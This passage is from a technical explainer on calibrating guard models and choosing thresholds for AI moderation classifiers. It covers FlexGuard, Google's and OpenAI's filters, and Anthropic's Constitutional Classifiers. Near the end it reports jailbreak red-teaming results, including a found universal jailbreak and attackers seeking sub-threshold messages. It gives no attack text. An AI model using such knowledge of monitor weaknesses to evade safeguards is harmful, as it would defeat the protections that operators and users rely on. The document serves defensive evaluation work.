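Later tests confirm that guard models are often poorly calibrated, and newer models are not consistently better. In the test by Lek and colleagues, the twelve existing models had average ECEs from 9.5% to 25.8%. Llama Guard 4 averaged 12.7%, worse than Llama Guard 3's 9.5%, and the largest Qwen3Guard model, released in 2025, averaged 13.8%.

Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average, 8.75%. It hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It calculates its score from the difference instead of predicting a verdict.

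Calibration error varies a lot between papers, even for the same model and benchmark. Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, ToxicChat, XSTest and BeaverTails, as did Lek and colleagues. The newer figures are lower in all eight cases. WildGuard's ECE on ToxicChat, for example, was 8.0% rather than 19.8%. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 4.5% for the smallest Qwen3Guard model on OpenAI's benchmark. Lek and colleagues measured 28.8%, but they ran the model in its strict mode, which may account for some of the difference. An operator comparing guard models should therefore measure them all the same way.

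Hu found that four dedicated guard models were better calibrated on average than the six general-purpose models tested on the same items. The guard models' ECEs ranged from 7.6% for Aegis to 17.8% for ShieldGemma, while the general-purpose models averaged 20.5%. Aegis and WildGuard had an advantage because their training data overlapped with some of the benchmarks. Without those benchmarks, the guard models averaged 13%.

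Good calibration did not mean good detection. Of the five general-purpose models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 12.7%, but it missed 54% of harmful items. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

Calibration was worst on formats that the guard models had not been trained to judge. Pham and colleagues tested six public guard models on judging records of AI agents' actions and applying policies supplied with each item. Each model had an ECE above 30% on at least one of the three benchmarks. The smallest Qwen3Guard model's ECE was below 10% on ordinary prompts and responses, but between 40% and 49% on these benchmarks.

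Pham and colleagues then trained that model on 1,000 safety cases, each written in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. Without confidence correction, the retrained model's ECE averaged 30% on the three benchmarks. Temperature scaling reduced this to 18.5% and contextual calibration to 15.3%. The best result, 7.9%, came from penalising the model during training when its confidence in one version of a case exceeded its reliability on the others. For temperature scaling, the temperature was fitted to labelled examples in the training formats and suited the new formats poorly.

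## FlexGuard: severity scores and several levels of strictness

Even a perfectly calibrated score gives the probability that an item breaks a rule but doesn't measure how bad the item is. Suppose a player in an online game calls another a pathetic loser. A harassment classifier might give a 98% probability that this is an insult, but the insult is mild. Now suppose someone asks a chatbot how long a certain virus survives in the air. The person is most likely a student or a nurse, but there may be a 3% chance that they are planning an attack.

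A games company that tolerates insults would want to allow the first message and hold the second for review. No single threshold on the probability does both, because any threshold low enough to flag the second message also flags the first. Under the cost rule, the threshold is 0.99 for the insult if missing it is a hundredth as bad as a false alarm, and about 0.001 for the attack if missing it is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Choosing between these thresholds requires an estimate of severity.

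### Why a probability threshold does not set strictness

A platform's strictness is how severe content must be before the platform acts on it. A threshold on a probability score instead sets how likely it must be that the content breaks one fixed policy. A perfect classifier for a policy against insults and death threats would score both at 1 and everything else at 0, so no threshold could allow the insults while blocking the threats. With an imperfect classifier, a higher threshold lets through content with less certain scores, which can include a disguised threat as well as a mild insult.

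Guard models' scores carry some information about severity, but not enough. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) sorted 988 harmful responses into four levels of severity. Llama Guard 3 flagged 10% of the responses at level 1, 46% at level 2, 77% at level 3 and 75% at level 4. Its average probability for "unsafe" was above 0.9 at every level and did not rise steadily with severity. These averages must cover only flagged responses, since the model flagged so few at level 1. Once Llama Guard 3 has flagged a response, its score is therefore a poor guide to how severe the harm is.

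The test set had several responses of different severity for 279 of the queries. Llama Guard 3's probabilities put these responses in the wrong order for 56 queries, MD-Judge's for 70, and those of BingoGuard, the guard model Yin and colleagues trained, for 80. BingoGuard's training included severity levels, but its "unsafe" probability still came from learning a yes-or-no label. It did much better when prompted for the level directly, with an average F1 of 78% across the levels, compared with 54% for GPT-4o given five examples.

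### The FlexBench test

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, built a benchmark called FlexBench to test guard models under policies of different strictness. It has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses from public moderation datasets, in five tiers of severity. Half of the items are benign, and the other half are split equally between low, moderate, high and extreme. The same items then serve for three policies, or regimes:

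| Regime | Tiers to flag | Share of items to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | low and above | 50% |
| Moderate | moderate and above | 37.5% |
| Loose | high and extreme | 25% |

To give existing guard models a fair chance, Ding and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each model and regime on validation data. BingoGuard got a cut-off on its severity levels instead. GPT-5 and ByteDance's Doubao-1.8, which are general-purpose models, got written instructions for each regime. These are the F1 scores, in percent, with a row added for a filter that flags everything:

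| Model | Prompts: strict | Moderate | Loose | Responses: strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 | 74.8 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 81.2 | 73.7 |
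| FlexGuard, fixed thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell by 16 points from its best regime to its worst, WildGuard's by 20 and BingoGuard's by 14. Ding and colleagues report Qwen3Guard's drop as 19.2%, measured relative to its best score.

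Part of each drop in F1 from strict to loose comes from the benchmark's design. Fewer items count as harmful under the loose policy, and this lower prevalence reduces precision and therefore F1. A classifier with a constant TPR of 80% and FPR of 10% would have an F1 of 84% under the strict policy and 76% under the loose one. About half of Qwen3Guard's drop could therefore occur even if its error rates stayed the same.

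Some of the thresholds for the existing models also look badly chosen. On responses in the moderate regime, WildGuard scored 54.5%, exactly what flagging everything would score. Its ordinary verdicts, with no tuning, scored 77.5%, and a search for the best threshold on similar validation data should have found one that scored close to that.

GPT-5 and Doubao-1.8 were at a different disadvantage, because they could not adapt to policy changes that were missing from their instructions. In the instructions that Ding and colleagues print, the strict and moderate versions for prompts have the same decision rule, and so do the moderate and loose versions for responses.

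Qwen3Guard shows how far changing a threshold can adapt a classifier to a different policy. Between "safe" and "unsafe", it has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. According to *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, a Mozilla.ai documentation page, such content passes only when the strict setting is off. On prompts under FlexBench's loose policy, Qwen3Guard scored 54.8% with the strict setting and 66.7% with the loose one. Tuning the probability threshold gave 67.1%, about the same as the loose setting, but both were far below FlexGuard's 78.3%.

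### Turning a written rubric into scores from 0 to 100

FlexGuard is a guard model that gives each item a harm category and a risk score from 0 to 100. Public training data have only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, so Ding and colleagues had a language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, score the training items using a written rubric. The rubric divides the scale into five tiers of 20 points and describes each tier for seven kinds of harm. For violence, a response with an action and a target but no specific steps is moderate, while a complete guide with tools and detailed steps is extreme.

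The judge starts from the middle of the band (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and adds or subtracts a few points. A response in the low tier starts at 30 and can gain 8 points for a high concentration of harmful content, 3 for a major risk factor and 3 if harm is the main theme. It would then score 44, above the moderate regime's threshold of 40, even though that regime allows the low tier.

The rubric measures severity mainly by how explicit and complete the content is. A full tutorial on pirating software can therefore score as high as a full guide to attacking someone. For prompts, the formula also adds points for clear intent and subtracts them for vague wording, so the score again mixes probability with severity. The question about the virus would probably score low because its purpose is unclear, no matter how grave the possible harm is.

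The judge sometimes contradicted the dataset's original label, so Ding and colleagues squeezed its raw scores into a separate range for each label:

- safe items: new score = 0.4 × raw score, which gives 0 to 40
- unsafe items: new score = 40 + 0.6 × raw score, which gives 40 to 100

This step raised the judge's agreement with human labels from 69.9% to 72.1% on prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% on responses, but it also moves some scores into different tiers. An unsafe item with a raw score of 50, in the middle of the moderate tier, moves to 70, in the high tier. If the formula applies to every item, as written, a threshold of 60 on the new scale corresponds to a raw score of 33 for unsafe items, and a threshold of 40 mostly reproduces the old binary labels.

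### Training and choosing a threshold

Ding and colleagues trained FlexGuard from Qwen3-8B, an open model, in two stages. First, it learned to imitate the judge's reasoning, categories and scores. Then they used reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO, in which the model produces several answers to each item and training favours the ones with above-average rewards. With r for the target score and r̂ for the model's score, the reward is:

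reward = 2 − 4 × |r̂ − r| / max(r, 100 − r) + category reward

The category reward is 1 for the right category and −1 for a wrong one. For a target of 70, an answer of 80 in the right category receives 2 − 40/70 + 1, or about 2.4, while an answer of 0 in the wrong category receives −3. An ordinary yes-or-no reward would be the same for scores of 75 and 100 if both were above the threshold.

Training on severity scores made a large difference. A version of the model trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels averaged 64% on prompts across the three regimes. Imitating the rescaled scores raised the average to 78%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 82%. When the reward covered only the category, the average was 70%, lower than the 78% reached without reinforcement learning.

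A deployer can take the threshold from the rubric's bands, which gives 20 for the strict regime, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. Alternatively, they can label a small validation set under the platform's own policy, try every threshold from 0 to 100 and keep the one with the highest F1. The second method helped most on responses under the loose regime, where it raised F1 from 77.0% to 82.4%. Rescaling may explain this, since it pushes moderately harmful responses above 60.

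Harm is much rarer in live traffic, so an operator with a limit on false positives would do better to set the threshold using the scores of the service's own benign traffic. FlexGuard writes out eight steps of reasoning before it gives a score, so it is slower than a guard model that answers in one word.

### How large the gains are

With tuned thresholds, FlexGuard averaged 81.8% on prompts, 4.5 points more than Doubao-1.8, the next best model. On responses it averaged 80.3%, 2.9 points more than GPT-5. Ding and colleagues report a 9.64% gain over GPT-5, but their results show a relative gain of 3.7%. Qwen3Guard, with its loose setting and no tuning, averaged 77.8% on responses, slightly better than GPT-5.

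FlexGuard also had the highest worst-regime F1, at 78.3% on prompts and 75.8% on responses. But its F1 on responses varied by 7 points between regimes, compared with less than 4 for BingoGuard.

#### Whether the severity labels are independent evidence

These gains count as evidence only if the benchmark's severity labels don't simply repeat the scores FlexGuard was trained on. A language model drafted the labels, with a rationale for each, and human annotators checked and corrected them in two rounds. A senior annotator settled disagreements. The drafts agreed with the human labels on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, so the annotators changed roughly a third of them.

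The drafting model used the same rubric prompts as the judge that scored the training data, and was probably the same model. For Doubao-1.6-Pro, Ding and colleagues report agreement of 69.9% and 63.2% with people who labelled 1,000 training items from scratch. Two separate measurements are unlikely to match to the first decimal place on both figures, so Ding and colleagues may have reported one measurement as two.

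Seeing a draft label and an argument for it can also sway an annotator. With the drafts, the annotators' pace rose from about 25 items an hour to about 90, or 40 seconds each. The second annotator reviewed existing labels, so the process doesn't show how often two people would independently choose the same tier. Yin and colleagues measured this for BingoGuard's test set by having at least three people label each of 200 responses. Agreement among the labelers was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

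The labels are therefore only partly independent. Human corrections keep the test from being circular, but FlexGuard has an advantage over models that learned other definitions of severity. On public benchmarks labeled by others, the advantage nearly disappears. FlexGuard averaged 84.0% on prompts, the same as Qwen3Guard in its loose setting and just below BingoGuard's 84.4%. On responses it averaged 88.3%, compared with 87.6% for Qwen3Guard. Those benchmarks have only binary labels, so they cannot show whether FlexGuard ranks severity better. Testing it on severity labels from an unrelated rubric, such as BingoGuard's, would show this.

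### Google's adjustable filters

Google lets developers who build on its Gemini models adjust content filters. As of October 2026, *Safety settings*, Google's guide for the ordinary Gemini API, lists five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. For each category, developers can turn the filter off or block content whose probability of being unsafe is high, at least medium, or at least low. The filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Protections against some harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on.

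The guide says that the "block few", "block some" and "block most" filters act on the probability that content is unsafe, not on its severity, though their names sound like levels of strictness. In its example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up," although many people would consider the second more severe. A developer can be stricter about hate speech than about sexual content, but cannot block only the most severe hate speech.

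Google's cloud version of the API offers more. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, it gives each response a probability score and a severity score in each of four categories. Developers can block on probability alone or use a method called SEVERITY, which blocks a response if either score reaches the chosen level. There is no method that uses severity alone. With the level set to "high", the two methods would treat these responses as follows:

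| Response | Probability | Severity | Probability method | SEVERITY method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious but mild insult | high | low | blocks | blocks |
| Ambiguous but grave threat | low | high | allows | blocks |
| Obvious and grave threat | high | high | blocks | blocks |

Neither method lets the games company allow the insult and block both threats. Adding severity makes the filter block more at every level, so it helps catch severe content that the classifier is unsure about, but the filter still blocks mild content that the classifier is sure about. The company could switch the harassment filter off, but then it would also stop filtering severe harassment.

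The cloud API also has a BLOCK_NONE setting, which returns both scores without blocking anything. A developer could use it to write a rule such as "block only when severity is high", but Google does not make the setting available to everyone. The "off" setting returns no scores. In the cloud console, a web page where developers can change settings without code, the filters use only probability.

Google's pages are also inconsistent about the default method. The guide lists SEVERITY for recent models, while *SafetySetting*, a reference page that Google no longer updates, lists probability. Developers can avoid the uncertainty by setting the method explicitly. They also need to retest their settings when they move to a new Gemini model, because Google may change the filters between models.

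## OpenAI's moderation model: a separate threshold for each harm

OpenAI's moderation model is a free classifier that gives a text or image a separate score for each of 13 kinds of harm. As with Google's adjustable filters, the developer has to decide how strict to be in each category.

### The 2022 model

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the classifier, which covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Three severe subcategories had their own scores: sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens violence, and extremely graphic violence. Each of the eight scores came from its own small network on top of a shared language model, so one message could score high in several categories.

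The table shows how often each harm appeared in random samples of OpenAI's traffic, and the area under the precision-recall curve for the 2022 model. The last column gives the area for the current model, from OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), on what appears to be the same public test set:

| Category | Share of random traffic | Area, 2022 model | Area, current model |
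|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.727 | 0.711 |

Rarity doesn't fully explain the differences. Harassment was the second most common harm, but the 2022 model's area for it was the second lowest. The areas also depend on how many examples of each harm the test set contains, so they don't show which harm the model detects best.

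Random sampling turns up very few examples of the rarest harms. At the rates in the table, 6,000 random messages would contain about two hateful threats and five cases of self-harm. Elsewhere in the paper, the rates for these two harms are 0.017% and 0.04%, about half as high. This difference is unsurprising, since the estimates may be based on only a handful of messages.

Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which the current model helps choose which messages people label. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 messages and picked about 2,000. Some were random, some scored above a threshold in at least one category, and some scored close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the messages chosen, or about 40 in 6,000, and self-harm made up 1.85%. Training on these messages improved the model more than training on random ones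 in every category.

### Scores, flags and unpublished thresholds

The current model dates from September 2024, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists no newer one between late May and early November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the model added two categories for advice on committing crimes and other wrongdoing, one of them for violent acts. That raised the total from 11 to 13.

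For each item, OpenAI's model returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories. It also returns an overall flag, which is on whenever at least one category is flagged. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

OpenAI does not publish its thresholds for flagging content, but examples suggest that they differ by category. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.377 for graphic violence, but is flagged only for violence. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes an image flagged for violence at 0.35. If both results came from the same version of the model, the threshold is no higher than 0.35 for violence but above 0.377 for graphic violence.

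Under the cost rule, a threshold of 0.35 on a calibrated score means a miss counts as nearly twice as bad as a false alarm. The more severe category has the higher threshold, but missing a graphic image matters less if the violence flag also catches it.

### Why one cut-off does not suit every category

Some developers ignore the flags and apply one threshold to all the scores. *OpenAI Moderation*, a Mozilla.ai documentation page, describes a tool that compares the highest of the 13 scores with a single threshold. In another forum thread, *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, the developer of a support bot for a Brazilian company reports that a customer's message about a faulty time clock was flagged for violence at 35.6%, probably because the Portuguese verb for clocking in also means to hit. The developer now blocks only messages that score above 50% in some category. This lets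 the time-clock message through, but would also allow a message that scores 45% for instructions on self-harm.

Suppose a service tests these two categories on its own traffic and measures the following rates:

| Cut-off | Violence: FPR | Violence: TPR | Self-harm instructions: FPR | Self-harm instructions: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1% | 60% | 0.001% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 85% | 0.005% | 30% |
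| 0.3 | 1.5% | 92% | 0.02% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 4.0% | 97% | 0.06% | 70% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the FPR is 120 times as high for violence as for self-harm instructions. Many people write about war films, boxing or history homework, and their messages get moderate violence scores, while few benign messages resemble instructions for self-harm. If the operator allows an FPR of 0.1% in each category, the violence threshold has to be 0.8. Using 0.8 for self-harm instructions as well would catch only 10% of them. A separate threshold of 0.1 would catch 70% and still keep the FPR for that category within 0.1%.

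*PGuard* (2026) describes a guard from Alibaba that reads a chat model's internal states and scores 29 categories of harm. Its developers set a threshold for each category on held-out data. In a single version of the guard, the thresholds range from 10% to 87%. The developers also set separate thresholds for prompts and responses, and for text with and without images.

An operator can test whether a shared threshold is good enough by finding the threshold that each group would need for the same FPR. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security detector for language models, uses this check on different sources of data. A shared threshold is good enough if the separate thresholds are close together, but if they are far apart, it produces too many false alarms on some sources and keeps the FPR lower than necessary on others. The same check works for categories.

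Equal false-positive rates would still not make flags equally reliable, because some harms are more common than others. Given the shares of traffic that Markov and colleagues found, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.5% would give a precision of 71% for sexual content and under 5% for threatening hate. At the same TPR, the FPR for threatening hate would have to fall to about 0.01% to match the precision for sexual content.

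Calibrated scores remove some of these difficulties. OpenAI says that its scores now more accurately represent the probability that content breaks the relevant policy. If the scores are calibrated on a service's own traffic, a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of a violation in every category, however rare the harm. A single threshold would then work if misses were equally serious relative to false alarms in every category. Categories where misses are relatively worse still need a lower threshold. Calibration is also hardest to check in rare categories, where an operator has few labelled examples.

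### How false alarms add up

A system that blocks a message when any category crosses its threshold has a higher FPR than any single category. The union bound limits the total:

total FPR ≤ FPR₁ + FPR₂ + … + FPR_k

A benign message that several categories flag adds to each category's false positive rate (FPR) but only once to the overall FPR, so the overall FPR can't exceed the sum of the category FPRs. With the eleven categories that OpenAI had before September 2024 and an FPR of 0.5% in each, the system could flag up to 5.5% of benign traffic. If the errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.995¹¹, or 5.4%. With 13 categories at the same FPR, the upper bound rises to 6.5%.

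The true figure depends on how much the false alarms overlap. Seven of OpenAI's 13 categories are subcategories of the other six. If every false alarm for a subcategory were also a false alarm for its parent, a rate of 0.5% per category would give a total of at most 3%. But the overlap isn't complete, because a subcategory can be flagged without its parent. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a forum version of the 2024 announcement, includes sample output in which the flag for threatening harassment is on while the one for harassment is off.

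Low false positive rates add up when there are many categories. Versions of *PGuard* intercepted between 3.7% and 5.1% of benign text prompts on average. With 29 categories and no overlap between their false positives, an average false positive rate of less than 0.2% per category would produce these totals.

The bound applies to any system that combines several scores in this way. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, calculated three scores for each prompt to a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked text over many steps. They flagged a prompt if any score crossed its threshold. When they set each threshold to flag 5% of 450 benign prompts, the combined FPR was about 14%. The union bound is 15%, and independent errors would give 14.3%.

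### Dividing the budget equally

Dividing a total budget of 1% equally among 13 categories leaves 0.077% for each, which requires at least 1,299 benign examples under the conformal rule. The same examples can be used for all the categories, because the model scores every message for every harm.

When Bach and colleagues divided a total of 5% by three, the combined FPR was 5.1%. Rounding probably explains the excess. A third of 5% of 450 prompts is 7.5 prompts, and three thresholds that each flag eight could together flag up to 24, or 5.3%. Dividing the 5% also reduced detection. On a model called Dream, the detector caught at least 78% of every type of attack when each score was allowed a 5% FPR, but only 56% of one type when 5% was the total for all three.

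Dividing the false-positive budget equally leaves part of it unused if false alarms overlap. With a total budget of 10%, Bach and colleagues measured a combined FPR of about 9%. To use the remainder, they put the three scores on a common scale, took the highest for each prompt and set one threshold for that score. The FPR rose to 10%, but detection rose by at most 2.5 percentage points in four comparisons.

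Such small gains suggest that the union bound was not the main cause of the gap between the detector's high AUROC and its low TPR, although Bach and colleagues blame it for most of that gap. A weighted combination of the scores, fitted to labelled attacks, made a much larger difference. It raised detection of one attack type from 21% to 54% but lowered detection of another from 91% to 78%.

### Dividing it by harm

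An operator may want to allow more false alarms for the worst harms. How many more depends on how severe and how common each harm is, and on how much more of it the classifier would catch as a result.

For example, suppose a service has a total budget of 1% for harassment and threatening hate. The two harms are as common as in OpenAI's random samples, which makes 5,500 harassing messages and 300 hateful threats per million. The classifier has these detection rates:

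| FPR allowed | Harassment caught | Threats caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 55% | 75% |
| 0.8% | 62% | 85% |

With 0.5% for each, the service misses 2,475 harassing messages and 75 threats. With 0.2% for harassment and 0.8% for threats, it misses 3,300 harassing messages and 45 threats. The unequal division catches 30 more threats but misses 825 more harassing messages, so it is better only if missing a threat is more than 27.5 times as bad as missing a harassing message.

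The general rule extends the slope rule for a single ROC curve. Let π_k be the prevalence of harm k and c_k the cost of missing one case. At the best division, this product is the same for every category:

π_k × c_k × slope of the ROC curve for harm k

If the product is higher for threats than for harassment, moving a little of the budget from harassment to threats prevents more harm than it lets through. The rule assumes that false alarms rarely overlap and do the same damage in every category, but the damage often differs. A false alarm for self-harm may only bring up a helpline number, while one for sexual content involving minors may get someone's account closed. An operator can account for this by dividing each product by the damage a false alarm does in that category.

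### Setting thresholds with few harmful examples

Rare categories can have too few harmful examples to set a separate threshold reliably. If a classifier catches 32 of 40 hateful threats, the estimated TPR is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 90%. If it catches 8 of 10, the estimate is the same, but the interval widens to about 49% to 94%. Choosing the threshold that does best on ten examples would mostly fit noise. At the rate found in OpenAI's random samples, finding 100 hateful threats would mean labelling about 330,000 messages.

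Active learning reduces that number to about 15,000, but it tends to select messages that the classifier already scores high. A TPR measured on them is too high, because harmful messages with low scores are rarely selected. The operator can correct this by weighting each message by the inverse of its chance of selection, provided that every message had some chance. Markov and colleagues select some messages at random, which gives every message that chance.

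#### Using benign messages alone

Bach and colleagues set their thresholds on benign prompts alone, as ConformalGuard does with email. A detector with thresholds set this way can catch very little. At a total budget of 5%, theirs caught only 8% of one type of attack on a model called LLaDA. Testing on 10 or 20 harmful examples is enough to reveal a failure that large.

The benign sample also has to match the kind of input the threshold will be used on. OpenAI's model gives every image without text a score of 0 in seven categories, including hate and harassment, because it scores these only on text. If half of the benign sample is such images, a threshold that flags 0.5% of the sample in one of these categories flags 1% of the texts. The chat model's responses also need their own sample, since even a refusal can trigger a flag when it discusses harmful content.

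#### Pooling related categories

An operator can combine a rare category with a similar, more common one and set a single threshold. In the 2022 random samples, hate was nearly six times as common as threatening hate, so pooling them provides many more examples. This works well if the two categories have similar score distributions. Otherwise, the common category determines the threshold, and the pooled TPR is a poor estimate of the rare category's TPR. The operator should still check the few examples of the rare harm separately.

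*Beyond the Flag* (2026) measures suicide risk in each text by taking the higher of OpenAI's scores for self-harm and for intent to self-harm. The researchers chose cut-offs of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 by eye to sort the texts into four levels, from indicators of risk to attempts. The scores for neighbouring levels overlapped so much that no fixed cut-off separated them cleanly, as one would expect from scores that measure probability rather than severity.

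#### Writing synthetic examples

Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to write examples of self-harm and graphic violence when they had almost no real ones. They used templates that varied details such as the narrator and the type of text. For categories that stayed rare, they later gave GPT-3 real examples to imitate and had people label the results.

They also tested 69,000 curated synthetic examples, many of them designed to stop the model from treating any mention of certain groups as hateful. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve on live traffic as they added data:

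| Category | Public data | With synthetic examples | With 60,000 live examples as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples helped the model detect hate, barely helped with self-harm and made it worse at detecting graphic violence. Labelled messages from live traffic helped far more in all four categories. In another test, adding twice as much unreviewed synthetic data as there was labelled data made the model worse.

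These results concern training, but synthetic examples are even riskier for choosing a threshold. A text that a language model wrote to illustrate self-harm may be more explicit than what people in distress write. Such texts would then score higher, so a threshold that catches 90% of them could miss most real cases. Synthetic examples can help rule out a threshold that is clearly too high, but not confirm that one is low enough.

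### Resetting thresholds after a model update

According to the guide, OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model, and custom policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". But the 2024 forum post says that because the new scores are calibrated, thresholds developers set on one model should work very similarly on later ones.

That promise did not apply to the switch from the older models, whose scores had a different scale. A forum user scored the same text with the old and new models. The harassment score rose from 0.46 to 0.89, while the score for graphic violence fell from 0.46 to 0.18. A developer with a threshold of 0.4 for graphic violence would have blocked the text before the switch and allowed it afterwards.

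The FPR can change between models even if both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the old model scores 100 of 10,000 messages at 0.6, and 60 of those 100 are harmful. A threshold of 0.5 produces 40 false alarms. A more accurate model might score the 60 harmful messages at 1 and the 40 benign ones at 0. It is also calibrated on these messages, but the same threshold now produces no false alarms. An operator who follows the cost rule could keep the threshold, while one with a false-positive budget could lower it to catch more harmful messages.

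OpenAI lets developers choose when to switch. The name "omni-moderation-latest" always points to the newest model, while "omni-moderation-2024-09-26" refers to one fixed version. OpenAI describes such fixed versions as a way to keep a model's behaviour consistent. With a fixed version, a developer can test a new model before moving to it:

1. Keep a recent sample of benign messages and all available labelled harmful ones, with separate sets for prompts and responses.
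2. Score them with both models.
3. For each category, find the new threshold that gives the intended FPR. If the old threshold was the tenth-highest of 10,000 benign scores, the new one is the tenth-highest score from the new model, whatever its value.
4. Measure the combined FPR, since the overlap between categories may have changed.
5. Read the messages on which the two models' decisions differ, especially harmful ones that the new model would let through.

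Developers who rely on OpenAI's flags also need to run the last two steps, because a new model can come with new thresholds behind the flags. Developers can use a fixed version only until OpenAI retires it. OpenAI ended access to its older text-only moderation models in October 2025, and developers who had set thresholds on those models' scores had to set them again on the new scores.

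## Anthropic's and Google's misuse classifiers: thresholds for live traffic

Developers who use OpenAI's moderation scores decide what happens after a flag. Anthropic and Google run classifiers on traffic to their own models to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. When one of these classifiers flags a harmless message, the user may get a refusal or an incomplete answer. The companies therefore have to keep false alarms very rare, but skilled attackers look for messages that score below the threshold.

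### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system. One classifier reads the user's input, and another reads the response as the chat model generates it. Both are language models trained largely on synthetic examples, which another model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content.

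The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic deliberately made it strict, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. In a test with cash rewards, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a domain. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. This result was encouraging about the method but of little use for choosing a threshold, since no company could deploy a filter that refuses so much traffic.

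Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers for the same harms, with many more examples of harmless content, and reset the thresholds. The refusal rate fell to 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. On a sample of prompts from the earlier test, the attack success rate was below the prototype's 0.5%. Higher thresholds alone could not have lowered both rates, so the new classifiers must have separated these attacks from benign traffic better. However, the participants had designed their attacks for the prototype, so the comparison favours the new classifiers.

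#### The version of January 2025

The version that Sharma and colleagues tested most fully covered only chemical weapons. They tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on the whole system's false positives:

- at most 0.5 percentage points above the unguarded model on WildChat conversations with several turns
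- at most 5% on WildChat conversations with a single turn
- at most 5 points above the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that tests for excessive refusals

This is the Neyman-Pearson rule with three limits instead of one. The paper does not explain the choice of limits, and it omits some details of the system for security reasons.

At these thresholds, the guarded model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from the training data, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. The refusal rate on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this increase was not statistically significant.

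The increase in refusals may be real even though it was not statistically significant. The paper's error bars treat the refusal rates with and without the classifiers as independent estimates. But if both systems handled the same conversations and responses, the classifiers could only add refusals, and 19 added refusals in 5,000 conversations would put the true increase between about 0.23 and 0.59 percentage points.

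In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by classifiers for chemical weapons content. Of the 339 people who got past the first of eight questions, four answered all eight, and Anthropic judged one of their strategies to be a universal jailbreak.

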